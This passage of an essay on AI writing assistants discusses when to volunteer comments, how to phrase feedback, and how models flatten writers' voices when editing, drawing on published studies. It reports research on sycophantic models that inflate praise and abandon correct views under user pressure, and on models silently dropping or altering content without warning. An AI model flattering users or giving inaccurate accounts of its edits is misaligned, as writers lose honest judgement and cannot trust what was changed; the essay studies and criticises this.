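A writer may also undo a deliberate choice because the assistant commented on it. Sommers's students made the changes their teachers wanted even when the draft suffered, and a hesitant essayist might delete good fragments because the assistant seemed to know better. The rule doesn't account for this loss. Worse, it makes the assistant comment more when writers do whatever it suggests, because they have a high *q*.

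One correction is to add the expected loss to the cost. Let *r* be the chance that the writer gives up a feature they had intended, and *v* the value of what they would lose. The assistant should then speak only if

*p* × *q* × *h* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *v*

If *r* is 0.25 and *v* is 4 for the fragments, the extra term is 0.8 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.8, and the threshold rises from 1 to 1.8. For the client's name, the extra term is close to zero because the writer almost certainly didn't mean to write "Okonkwo". The extra term therefore mostly discourages comments on style, which could do the most damage to the writer's voice.

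The rule also applies to each comment separately, so ten comments that each score 1.2 would all pass, and the writer would have to read them all. The tenth surely burdens the writer more than the first, if only because the writer has stopped reading carefully. Wikipedia's developers set no limit on how many Tone Checks a newcomer could see in one session, but planned to consider one if too many people gave up. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* reports that other editors undid 24.7% of the edits with several prompts, compared with 13.8% of those with one. The worst edits probably set off the most prompts, so this doesn't show that repeated prompts did harm, but it gives little reason to think they helped.

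Nagging over time is easier to deal with, because a refusal tells the assistant what the writer wants. Once the essayist says that the fragments are deliberate, *p* is close to zero for the rest of the essay, and the assistant should not raise them again. The refusal doesn't cover everything the person writes, though, since someone who likes fragments in an essay may still leave one in a grant report by accident.

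Finally, the rule doesn't specify whose harm counts. If only harm to the writer matters, an assistant helping with a peer review would have no reason to mention a sentence that humiliates a student author. It seems reasonable to count harm to readers too, at least when deciding whether to comment. The writer can still keep the sentence. Overriding the writer, for their own good or anyone else's, would need a much stronger justification than commenting does.

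### Angry, blunt and grieving drafts

A tenant asks for a spelling check on a message to a landlord:

> Six weeks without hot water and you sent me a thumbs up. Fix the boiler or I will make you regret it.

The tenant knows the message is angry, so a warning that it "may come across as angry" would be useless, and slightly insulting after six weeks of cold showers. The last few words probably mean that the tenant will report the landlord to the local housing authority, but the landlord could read them as a threat of violence and show the message to the police. If the chance that the tenant hasn't thought of this is 0.6, the chance that they would change the wording is 0.7 and the harm is 10, the product is 4.2. The assistant can point out the problem and suggest naming the housing authority, which would alarm the landlord at least as much without making the tenant sound calmer.

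Bluntness is often less of a problem than it looks. Suppose that someone asks for the same kind of check on a resignation letter:

> I resign. My last day is 14 March. Please send my final payslip to my home address.

The writer of this resignation letter has probably noticed that it doesn't thank the employer, as many such letters do. The letter gives the date and makes a clear request, and leaving out the thanks may be the only comment on the job that the writer wants to make. An assistant may be inclined to mention the omission, but mentioning it comes to 0.1 × 0.2 × 3, or 0.06, which is far too low to be worthwhile.

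The answer changes if the writer adds that Dana has never been competent to run the team. The writer clearly means it but may not have considered that the company could keep the letter for years, or that a future employer might ask Dana for a reference. Multiplying values of 0.4, 0.4 and 10 gives 1.6. That is enough to justify a single comment, although someone who rates the harm at 5 instead of 10 would reasonably stay silent.

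Grief changes the cost of the comment itself. Someone pastes in a post for friends and family and asks the assistant to check the spelling:

> Mum died on Tuesday. I bought her milk again this morning. Funeral is the 9th at 2, St Annes, come if you knew her come if you didnt.

The assistant should put the apostrophes in "St Anne's" and "didn't" and leave the rest alone. An editor could add a comma before the second "come", but the line is clear and sounds like a person talking. A remark about style could be hurtful here, so the harm of a comment might be 5 instead of 1. The assistant should still mention conflicting dates if the post gives the 9th in one place and the 10th in another, because people could miss the funeral.

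A harder case is a post that also says Mum's brother couldn't be bothered to visit. The writer may regret this once the brother reads it, a few days before they meet at the funeral. With values of 0.4, 0.4 and a harm of 15, the product is 2.4, below the threshold of 5. If the harm were 35, the product would be 5.6 and the assistant should mention the problem. A close friend might know whether the brother had stayed away or had been ill himself, but the assistant doesn't, so it should probably say nothing. If anything in the post suggested that the writer was in danger, the assistant should respond to that before considering the writing.

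### One note, after the work

An assistant should first do what the writer asked and then volunteer at most one note, so the writer can take the finished work and ignore the rest. The exception is a problem that would make the requested work pointless, such as the nursing applicant's two conflicting accounts of the decision.

If several problems are worth raising, the assistant can list clear mistakes together, since each takes a second to check. It should raise only the most important question of tone or style and offer to say more.

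The note should give a reason that the writer can judge, preferably something about the reader that the writer may not know. It should also be honest about uncertainty. After volunteers had helped to test Tone Check for weaknesses, its developers changed the prompt to show more clearly how unsure the model was. For the letter about Dana, the note might be:

> I fixed two typos. You didn't ask about the sentence on Dana, but your employer may keep the letter on file, and she could be asked for a reference later. The letter would work without that sentence, but I've left it in.

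If the writer answers that Dana has it coming, the assistant should drop the subject, even when the next draft arrives. It also shouldn't change "never been competent" to "sometimes struggled" while fixing a comma. Only new information would justify another comment, such as the writer mentioning that the letter is going to the whole company.

Writers often don't answer a note. If the note was about tone, the assistant should treat the silence as a refusal. But it should raise a probable mistake again, especially if it is about to send the message for the writer. If the email to Ms. Okafor still says "Okonkwo" and the writer types "ok send it", the assistant should ask about the name once more before sending.

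## Wording comments so the writer can use or refuse them

An assistant that has good reason to raise a problem can still raise it badly. Suppose someone is writing to a local newspaper and asks for feedback on this draft:

> I learned to swim at Millbrook Baths when I was forty-one. My daughter was six and thought it was the funniest thing she had ever seen. The water is too cold and the clock has been wrong since 2009. The council says the baths lose £180,000 a year. Everybody knows that figure is rubbish. Where are the kids supposed to swim, the canal? The council votes on Thursday. Write to your councillor.

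The weakest sentence calls the figure rubbish without giving a reason, so it will only persuade people who already distrust the council. The assistant could word its comment on this so that it more or less decides what the writer does next, or leaves that decision almost entirely to the writer.

### How much control a comment takes

Richard Straub classified teachers' comments by how much control they take over a student's choices. In *Twelve Readers*, Straub and Lunsford arranged teachers' styles along a spectrum, from correcting the text like an editor to mostly explaining how they understood it as a reader. The table gives five versions of one remark about the baths, starting with the most controlling.

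| Form | The comment | What the writer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The assistant changes the sentence to "That figure is open to question." | Whether to change it back |
| Command | "Give evidence that the figure is wrong." | Which evidence to use |
| Advice | "You could say what the figure leaves out." | Whether to do that, and what to say |
| Question | "What makes you think the figure is wrong?" | What the answer is, and whether it belongs in the letter |
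| Reader's response | "Someone who believes the council gets no reason here to change their mind." | Whether that matters, and what to do about it |

The correction is the worst of these for the writer's voice, because it replaces "rubbish" with a phrase that a council press officer might use. The letter would also still give no reason for the remark. The command assumes that the writer has evidence. The question is probably the most useful, because only the writer knows the reason.

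The differences between neighbouring forms are small. Straub's critic Jean Chandler saw little difference between "Can you elaborate on this point?" and "I suggest you elaborate on this point". Straub largely agreed in a reply printed after Fife and O'Neill's *Re-seeing Research on Response* (1997), and described the categories as typical degrees of control, "not a firm hierarchy".

Fife and O'Neill's more serious objection was that Straub studied comments on the page as though the teacher always spoke first. In many classes, students were already handing in their own assessment of a draft along with it, so the teacher's comments answered something the student had said. This gives the student far more control than changing "you need to" to "you might". If the letter writer says "I know the bit about the money is weak", even a blunt command about that sentence helps with a problem the writer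 has chosen. An assistant can do the same by responding to what the writer has said about the draft, or by asking what they think of it.

A teacher who writes "I got lost here" is reporting something that happened, but an assistant that writes the same words is predicting that other readers will get lost. It can avoid pretending to have been lost by naming a likely reader and describing what the text has told that reader so far, as in the last row of the table. Such a comment keeps most of the value of a reader's response. Participants in *Students' Perceptions of Written Instructor Feedback on Student Writing* preferred comments from a reader's perspective, which can show writers where they haven't yet put what they meant on the page.

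### What writers like and what they act on

In *Students' Reactions to Teacher Comments*, Straub (1997) asked 142 first-year college students what they thought of various comments on a sample of writing. They liked advice, open questions and explanations best. They disliked comments that tried to control their writing and comments that gave them no useful criticism. The University of Waterloo's *Types of response* gives Straub's full order of preference: explanations, advice, praise, open questions, closed questions, commands and, last, criticism. Its example of criticism, "This conclusion is too repetitive," doesn't tell the writer what to do next, as a command would.

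People may prefer one kind of comment but act equally well on another. For *Feedback on Feedback*, Treglia (2008) interviewed fourteen community-college students about the comments two teachers had written on their essays. Nine preferred comments softened with a "perhaps" or a compliment, three preferred straightforward ones, and two didn't mind. But the students said they understood both kinds equally well and revised equally well after either. They most valued comments that acknowledged something in their writing, made a specific suggestion and gave them a choice. Many found blunt instructions discouraging when the teacher didn't seem to trust them to revise.

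In a randomised experiment, students acted on commands more often than on questions. Cowan, Evans-Tokaryk and colleagues (2021), in *Phrasing Feedback to Improve Students' Writing in a Large First-Year Humanities Course*, divided 67 history students at the University of Toronto Mississauga into three groups. Each student received ten marginal comments on an essay, all phrased as questions ("Where is the thesis statement?"), all as statements ("The thesis statement needs to be more clear") or all as commands ("Write a clearer thesis statement"). Two raters checked what each student had done about each comment. The researchers estimated that students were about half as likely to act on a question as on a command. Statements fell in between and didn't differ significantly from commands overall. Phrasing made no difference for comments on language, such as a badly chosen word.

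Cowan and colleagues suggest that some students took the questions literally. A student who reads "Can you find more evidence to support this claim?" may decide the answer is no. The teaching assistants also disliked the format and said that writing only questions could feel passive-aggressive.

This is better evidence than tutors have usually had in their long argument over questions and instructions, but it doesn't settle the argument. The experiment measured the revised essay, not the student's next one, which was what Brooks cared about. The students also had a strong reason to obey, because part of their grade depended on how much they improved the essay. And the raters gave a zero to any unchanged passage, whether the student had ignored the comment or had considered it and sensibly refused. So the experiment mainly shows that students follow commands more often than questions when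 they get marks for doing so, and nobody will be marking the letter about the baths.

Still, the students who answered "no" give an assistant one more reason to state its criticisms plainly and ask questions only about what it needs to know.

### Making the problem clear

Nelson and Schunn (2009), in *The nature of feedback*, studied which features of a comment lead a writer to use it. Their data came from a history course at the University of Pittsburgh, where students anonymously reviewed and graded one another's papers. They split the reviews of 24 papers into 1,073 remarks. Coders noted, among other things, whether each criticism located the problem, explained it or offered a solution, then compared drafts to see whether the writer had acted on it.

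Of the ten features they tested, only offering a solution had a significant direct effect. Writers acted on 58% of the comments that offered one and 48% of those that didn't. Locating the problem made almost no difference (55% with, 54% without), and explaining it made little (52% with, 55% without). Writers made 43% of the changes whether or not a set of comments included praise. Even the result for solutions is a little uncertain, because if none of the ten features had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant.

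Nelson and Schunn had expected these features to work indirectly, by helping writers understand the comment or agree with it. Writers were 23% more likely to act on a comment when they understood the problem, and they understood it more often when the reviewer offered a solution, said where the problem was, or summarised the paper. Agreement had no significant effect. Writers understood the problem less often when the reviewer explained it, perhaps because students explain things badly or because reviewers mainly explain problems that are hard to grasp anyway. The researchers inferred understanding from remarks that writers left about their reviews, and many writers left none, so this part of the study uses about 150 comments.

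It seems that writers need to understand a comment before they can act on it or argue with it, and that teachers overestimate how often they do. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How to talk with a student who isn't there* describes a study of history students whose teachers had told them that their essays needed "more analysis". Only 51% could explain what analysis meant. Comments from assistants such as "strengthen the hook" and "elevate the tone" can cause the same problem.

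Writers also forget many of the comments they read. *An exploratory field study of students' memory for written feedback comments* (2024) tested 279 students a few days after their teachers commented on a practice exam. On average, they remembered a quarter of the comments, and they remembered criticism better than praise. Forgetting matters less to someone revising a letter, who can reread the comments, than to a student who hopes to write better next time.

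None of this advice guarantees a particular result. Wingard and Geosits (2014) quote a review that found no one-to-one relationship between the type of feedback and the revisions that follow. Yang and Schunn (2026) report that the benefits of peer feedback still vary widely from one course or assignment to another.

### When using a comment does no good

Most of these studies count a comment as successful if the writer used it. But a writer can adopt bad advice, as Carino's chemistry student did by moving the thesis of a lab report, or be right to reject good advice. "Add figures of your own" is sensible advice for most people arguing about a budget, but the letter writer may know that the newspaper cuts anything over a hundred words, or that the only person with better figures works for the council and can't be quoted.

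In Nelson and Schunn's study, two experts agreed with over 92% of the students' comments, so using them was usually wise. But the study measured the revised document, not how people write afterwards. The same is true of a 2016 study by Patchan and colleagues, an earlier one by Cho and MacArthur, and, according to Wu and Schunn (2021), most research on peer review.

Nelson and Schunn's students acted on a little over half of their classmates' criticisms, a far larger share than the ICLR reviewers used of the AI system's comments. But the students had to revise for a grade, whereas the reviewers had finished the chore of reviewing and could ignore the advice. The difference is therefore very weak evidence about whether people trust an assistant less than a classmate.

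Feedback can also make people do worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who didn't, with 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, a moderate gain, but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons (38%, according to *Performance Management*, a book for managers). Neither chance variation between samples nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this.

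Kluger and DeNisi's 1998 article *Feedback Interventions* offers an explanation based on attention. People compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap, but they can only attend to a few gaps at once. Feedback helps when it directs their attention to the task. It is riskier when it directs attention to themselves, because thinking about how good they are uses up effort that a difficult task needs. As this theory predicts, feedback had weaker effects when it contained praise or destructive criticism. It worked better when people had a clear goal. It worked worse on complex or unfamiliar tasks, so it may be least effective for the people who most need it.

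These comparisons covered many kinds of task, and Kluger and DeNisi admit that they have no good theory of why feedback helps more with some than with others. Writing is complex, though, and unusually personal. "The figure needs a reason" keeps the letter writer's attention on the council's figure, while "You're a natural storyteller" and "this is amateurish" both draw it away.

Education researchers use the term feedback literacy for the ability to understand, judge and use comments. It may help explain another of Cowan and colleagues' results, that students in the top fifth of the class did about as well with questions as with commands, while those just below them did worse with questions. Stronger students may be better at working out what a comment means. An assistant usually can't tell how practised a writer is at this, so it should give a reason with every comment that isn't a plain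 correction. The writer can then weigh the reason, even if they don't trust their own judgement of prose.

### Agreeing too readily

An assistant that worries about taking over a draft could become sycophantic and praise everything in it, which also does the writer a disservice. The letter writer asked for an opinion, and an assistant that calls the letter powerful but doesn't comment on the figure has withheld that opinion.

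*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how a user's remark about a piece changes a model's feedback on it. The study compared feedback from GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on poems, arguments and mathematical work with and without such a remark. With no special instructions, and leaving out ties, the model's feedback was more positive with the remark in 94.7% of cases when the user said they really liked the piece, 79.5% when they said they had written it, and 2.2% when they said they really disliked it. Telling the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement reduced the first figure to 65.2%, still above the 50% expected if the remark had no effect.

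This complicates Fife and O'Neill's advice to let the writer speak first. An assistant may judge a draft too kindly if the writer begins with "I'm really pleased with this", or too harshly if the writer begins by apologising. It should use the writer's remarks to decide what to discuss, and base its judgement on the draft.

Naveed and Fain then tested whether sycophancy affects people's writing. They asked 198 adults in the United States to write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person got at least two rounds of feedback from one of four versions of the model and made all the changes themselves. The objective version had instructions to be accurate and to disagree when necessary. The soft-sycophantic version affirmed people before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic version avoided criticism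 altogether. The baseline had no such instructions.

| Version of the assistant | Average words added | Average gain in score (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.65 | 0.337 |
| Baseline | 8.88 | 0.285 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 6.69 | 0.316 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.78 | 0.239 |

People added significantly more words with the objective version than with the soft-sycophantic one. But once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first drafts, the final emails were about equally good in all four groups. A different AI model scored the emails without knowing which assistant had helped. The tasks were easy, and 64% of the participants rated their own English as advanced, so there may have been little to improve. The scoring guide also didn't cover whether an email sounded like the person who wrote it. The emails were two short complaints, so the results don't show that flattery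 is harmless to a writer whose argument contradicts itself.

The ratings of the assistants come from a companion study, in which 200 other people discussed questions such as the four-day working week with the same four versions. The researchers didn't report ratings from the people who wrote the emails. Participants in the companion study gave the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with the baseline (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). Making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline didn't raise its ratings, perhaps because the baseline was already so agreeable. But in a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline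 and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic version.

It isn't clear what people disliked about the objective version. Its instructions were to "push back directly" and skip unnecessary praise, so it differed in manner as well as in honesty. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two. If people disliked the manner, better wording could make honest feedback more welcome. If they prefer agreement, an assistant that gives honest feedback will get lower ratings, and a company that trains its models on those ratings will tend to make them less honest.

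Kluger and DeNisi describe an old example of the same confusion. In an influential 1956 review, the psychologist Robert Ammons took the fact that people often like feedback as evidence that it improves their performance.

Users should be able to choose the tone of feedback. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lets context alone override as many of its default instructions as possible, partly to avoid being paternalistic. A novelist who asks for savage notes should therefore get them, and someone showing a poem to anyone for the first time can have gentle ones. The tone should not change which main problem the assistant identifies.

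### From a bad set of comments to a better one

Here is the kind of feedback that the letter about the baths might easily receive:

> Great letter! Your passion comes through clearly. It could be even stronger with a more compelling hook, statistics to support your argument, more varied sentence structure, an acknowledgment of the council's position for balance, and a clear call to action at the end. The detail about the clock is distracting, "rubbish" is unprofessional, and the question about the canal may come across as sarcastic.

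The opening praises the writer's passion, which doesn't help them revise. The letter already ends with a call to action and reports the council's position. The fourth comment raises the only serious problem, but it looks no more important than the others and doesn't identify the sentence it applies to. Several comments present a preference as a fact. A writer who followed every comment would lose the clock, the canal and "rubbish", leaving a letter that anyone could have sent.

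The assistant should first work out what the writer wants the text to achieve. A letter might be meant to get neighbours to contact their councillors before a vote, for example. The assistant can then rank the problems by how much they interfere with that purpose and leave most of them out. Three or four comments are usually enough for a page, and a writer who wants more can ask. Each comment should quote the relevant words and describe their effect on a particular reader before suggesting a fix, because a writer who accepts the description may think of a better one. If a comment is a matter of taste, the assistant should say so. It should also point to something in the text that works and explain why, so that the writer doesn't cut it while revising.

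> I'd work on "Everybody knows that figure is rubbish", because it gives a neighbour who believes the council no reason to change their mind. What makes you think the figure is wrong? If you can't show that it is, you could argue that the baths are worth the money. "Thursday" could confuse people if the paper comes out on a Friday, so I'd add the date. I'd also end on the canal, because it's the line people will repeat, but that's only my taste, and you may prefer to finish by telling them what to do. I'd keep the clock, because it shows that you've been going there for years without your having to say so.

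The writer can refuse any of these comments without giving a reason, because the assistant hasn't touched the draft. Suppose they answer that the newspaper debunked the council's figure last week, so everybody in Millbrook really does know. That is a good reason for the assistant to change its view. If they only answer "no, leave it", the assistant should leave the line alone, but it has no reason to change its opinion of it. Naveed and Fain instructed both sycophantic versions of the model in their experiment to move towards the user's view after any objection. A writer who gets that treatment can't tell whether their objection was a good one.

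The difference shows if the writer later asks whether the letter is ready to send. The assistant has accepted the decision about the figure, and can still give an honest answer:

> Yes, I'd send it. The line about the figure will please people who already doubt the council and probably won't win over anyone else, but the rest of the letter might.

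## Editing a text without changing its voice or meaning

An assistant that edits a text, rather than commenting on it, changes sentences before the writer has agreed, and a writer who doesn't notice a change will keep it. The assistant therefore has to correct what is wrong and leave everything else alone, which is surprisingly hard for models.

### What models do to a draft

Abdulhai and colleagues took student essays on self-driving cars from a collection of 86, all written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and then revised the essay unaided, so the researchers could compare the student's own revision with a model's version of the same draft. They used three small models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first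 paragraph, and expand on its ideas.

The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31–56%. Readers of an opinion piece rely heavily on "I" and "we" to recognize that a particular person is speaking, so cutting this many pronouns seriously weakens the author's voice.

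However, the study's instruction for minimal edits, given in its appendix as "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," limited only the length. A model could replace every sentence and still follow it. On a measure of how much the vocabulary changed, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476 for a general revision and at least 0.57 under this instruction, while the students' own revisions were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Because the instruction asked for a rewrite, these figures are weak evidence of how much a model changes when asked for as few edits as possible.

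The grammar instruction was a fairer test. To measure changes in meaning, the researchers turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Agarwal and colleagues used to compare Indian and American essays, and calculated how far it moved after editing. When the models had only the essay, correcting the grammar moved it by 0.010 to 0.013. When Gemini and GPT-5-mini also had the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording, the essays moved about three times as far (0.033 and 0.042). The comments probably explain part of the reversed conclusion about self-driving cars. Claude Haiku also added that the tension would last "until production costs are reduced", which reads like an answer to an expert's comment. An assistant faces the same conflict when a student pastes in a teacher's remarks but asks only for grammar corrections. It should correct the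 grammar and leave the remarks to the student.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked. About half used it lightly, twelve refused to let it write anything, and the rest relied on it heavily. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without the model did, but they were just as satisfied. Their essays were also 68.9% more likely to take no side.

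The study assigned access to the model at random, but people chose for themselves whether to use it heavily. Someone with no strong opinion about money may be more likely to hand the essay over to the model, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. The study therefore can't establish that heavy use made people's essays neutral, or that it caused the whole difference in the ratings.

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared 300 personal stories with rewrites by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of people talking. Each model rewrote every story, and van Nuenen measured 13 features of style before and after. Each feature changed in the same direction with all three models. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas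 rose by 67%. Dashes appeared in 26% of the original stories and 72% of the rewrites. The results were almost the same whether the models were told to "improve" the story or just to "rewrite" it.

One person writing about a breakup ended with "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 changed this to "I cannot stop crying", which means the same thing but makes the writer sound calmer.

Van Nuenen also asked the models to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone". This reduced the average size of the changes from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations (researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large). So the request is worth making, but it removes only about a third of the effect. It limited what the models added more than what they removed. The increases in emotional words and word length shrank by more than half, but the loss of first-person pronouns and of small grammatical words such as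 "the" and "of" shrank by only 10–15%. Contractions were an exception, because GPT-5.4 and Claude stopped removing them and even added a few. Perhaps this is because contractions are a more obvious sign of a personal voice than the other features.

Asking a model to preserve voice can even make its writing more theatrical. One narrator worried about a stranger online who had taken the name "disgusting trash", and explained simply that they loved keeping people happy, "including strangers". Claude changed this to "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers", which doesn't sound like the narrator.

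The largest study covers more than 880,000 texts, though the AI models it tested are older. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, first looked at stories on Reddit, local news articles and the abstracts of computer science papers published since 2018. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, writing complexity began to vary less in all three. Growth in AI-written text predicted later declines in variety among the stories and abstracts, but not among the news articles, perhaps because newspapers have editors. Other things also changed in those years, so the researchers ran an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 2,000 stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT. Where variation fell significantly, it fell by 21% to 50%. In one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, variation rose, though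 not significantly.

Sourati and colleagues then trained classifiers to guess authors' traits, using texts by people who had answered questionnaires about themselves. After models rewrote the texts, the classifiers' scores fell by about six percentage points, and their mistakes were skewed, for example towards guessing that the author was older. The models removed only some personal habits. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the journal version of August 2026, reports that some clues survived, such as the link between neuroticism and words for negative emotions.

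### Whether the meaning survives

Sourati and colleagues concluded that rewriting preserves a text's core meaning, while Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that it changes the meaning. Both can be right because they measured different things.

Sourati and colleagues compared the embedding of each original with that of its rewrite, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1. These scores mostly reflect a text's subject and general content. If a model reversed the meaning of one clause in an essay on self-driving cars, the essay would probably still score very high because nearly all its points would be the same. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far and in which direction each essay moved compared with the student's own revision, and they also read what the models had done to particular claims.

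The tasks differed as well. Sourati and colleagues asked for polishing and rephrasing, whereas some of Abdulhai and colleagues' instructions called for new material.

Van Nuenen's rewrites averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 on a similarity scale where unrelated texts averaged 0.22, so by that measure they stayed close to the original stories. But they contained fewer words such as "because" and "therefore", and more phrases such as "looking back". If someone writes that they left a job because of their mother, and the edit says that they left the job and cared for their mother, the edit keeps the events but drops the writer's reason. That change would hardly lower a similarity score.

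Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, give the example of a recipe in which 200 grams of butter becomes 800. They wrote separate scoring rules for 52 kinds of document so that such a change would count heavily. General similarity measures, including another AI model's judgement, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in those stricter scores, so a high similarity score is poor evidence that an edit is safe.

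Abdulhai and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because embeddings pick up style as well as content. The essays could have moved in a common direction partly because they all became more formal. The clearest evidence that claims changed comes from a handful of chosen examples, which can't show how often this happens. Some of the changes are also subtler than a reversal. One student set out four objections to self-driving cars before supporting them. In a general revision, GPT-5-mini kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to an admission that the technology "is imperfect". As a result, the student seems to have thought about self-driving cars less.

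The average hardly matters to someone with a letter to send. A tenant who writes that the boiler "has not worked since March" needs the edited letter to keep the "not", however faithful the rest of it is.

### Why different models edit alike

The models' edits resemble one another even though several companies built them separately. Sourati and colleagues trace this partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A model that favours likely continuations will tend to replace an unusual phrase with a more common one. In an interview for Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati adds that these collections often overrepresent dominant languages and ideologies. Van Nuenen's results fit the explanation about likely continuations fairly well, because an older model, GPT-2, could predict the rewrites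 more easily than the originals, even though the rewrites had a wider vocabulary.

Prediction can't be the whole explanation, because the internet is full of contractions and people talking about themselves. A later stage of training may matter more. Companies ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind they preferred. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this rewards whatever most readers find convincing, which would explain why the models made the essays both more emotional and more analytical. According to Sourati and colleagues, the group of raters is also limited, so the model learns their idea of good writing. A rater who compares two edits of a stranger's draft can tell which one reads more smoothly, but can't know what the stranger would miss from the original. Many writers also like the polished version of their own work, at least at first, so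 their ratings may reward the same kind of editing.

Models may also be trained on too few examples of text that should be left alone. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) describes a grammar-correction system whose developers further trained an ordinary language model, gradually increasing the share of examples that needed no correction. It became the best single model of its kind on a standard test. This suggests that developers can train language models not to edit excessively.

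Sourati and colleagues warn that the similarity could also grow over time, because text that models have edited ends up online and in the training data of later models. All of this is still fairly speculative, and Van Nuenen says the study can't separate these causes. Researchers could learn more by giving the same drafts to one model before and after its training on raters' preferences.

### Whether newer models can hold back

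The models Van Nuenen tested were among the strongest available in early 2026, so the problem isn't confined to old or small ones. But a request to improve a story gives a model a lot of freedom. Karpo and Chernodub tested more strictly whether models can correct errors without changing anything else. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four less capable models edit English learners' essays, then compared the edits with human experts' corrections.

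A model's precision was the share of its edits that matched the experts' corrections, and its recall was the share of the experts' corrections that it made. When the models were told only to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, precision was often below 45%. This exaggerates the problem a little, because many errors have more than one good correction, but the models were clearly changing a lot that the experts had left alone. Telling the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised precision but lowered recall by between 6 and 22 percentage points, so they missed more real errors.

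Karpo and Chernodub then gave the models a list of 25 types of error that they could correct. Adding the list to a prompt that already contained examples helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but made GPT-5.4 and the smaller commercial models worse. Gemini did even better with a different prompt, which had a plain list of what to fix and what to leave, and five examples, one of which needed no edit. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a precision of 82.29% on the standard test, against 82.28% for the specially trained system. So a current model can be quite restrained if its instructions are specific enough, although even then almost a fifth of its edits differed from the experts'.

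The researchers also found that models edit more heavily when given one sentence at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 33.8% of sentences untouched when given each one alone, and 50.5% when given 120 together. The strongest models struck the best balance with batches of about 15. The sentences were unrelated and in random order, so the effect may differ in a connected draft.

Restrained editing seems to preserve some traces of the writer. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) took 450 essays by people learning English and asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's native language from nine possibilities.

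| Version of the essay | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal corrections by human experts | 85.1% |
| Minimal corrections by a specialised system | 84.2% |
| Grammar corrected by GPT-4o-mini, with no limit on edits | 64.9% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini | 28.7% |

One Hindi speaker wrote about searching "the way how to learn english". The experts changed this to "searches for the way to learn English", which is correct but still slightly unusual. GPT-4o-mini, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote "searches for ways to learn English", which is what a native speaker would probably say. A native language is only one part of a writer's voice, and some writers would be glad to hide it. But the essays kept most of the signs of their writers' native languages when the experts corrected only the errors, so those signs can't have been mainly errors.

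*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents another way to restrain a model. The researchers have it correct the same text several times and keep only the edits that recur. Nearly every version should fix a missing apostrophe, but a model that swaps one adjective for another may pick a different one each time. The method reduces unnecessary changes without further training, but it wouldn't prevent a change that the model makes every time, such as expanding "can't".

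Models can also lose content over a long editing session. Laban and colleagues gave models pairs of tasks in which the second undid the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again, so a perfect model would have ended with the original document. After two tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost between 3% and 6% of the content. After twenty, they had lost an average of 25%. The errors were few but severe, and the output included no warning about them. These tasks are much harder than proofreading, so a writer would probably lose much less than a quarter of an essay. But over twenty rounds of small changes, the writer could easily miss a sentence that the model deleted early on.

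### A procedure for restrained editing

The evidence supports a method that copyeditors would mostly recognise. The assistant should start by turning the request into a short list of what it may change and what it will leave. For "fix the grammar", it may change spelling, grammar and punctuation, and it should leave word choice, sentence length, contractions, the order of ideas and every "I". If the writer has asked for a heavier edit, the list will allow more changes. Such a list should work better than a promise to preserve the writer's voice because it names the features that models tend to remove, and anyone can check whether the assistant kept to it.

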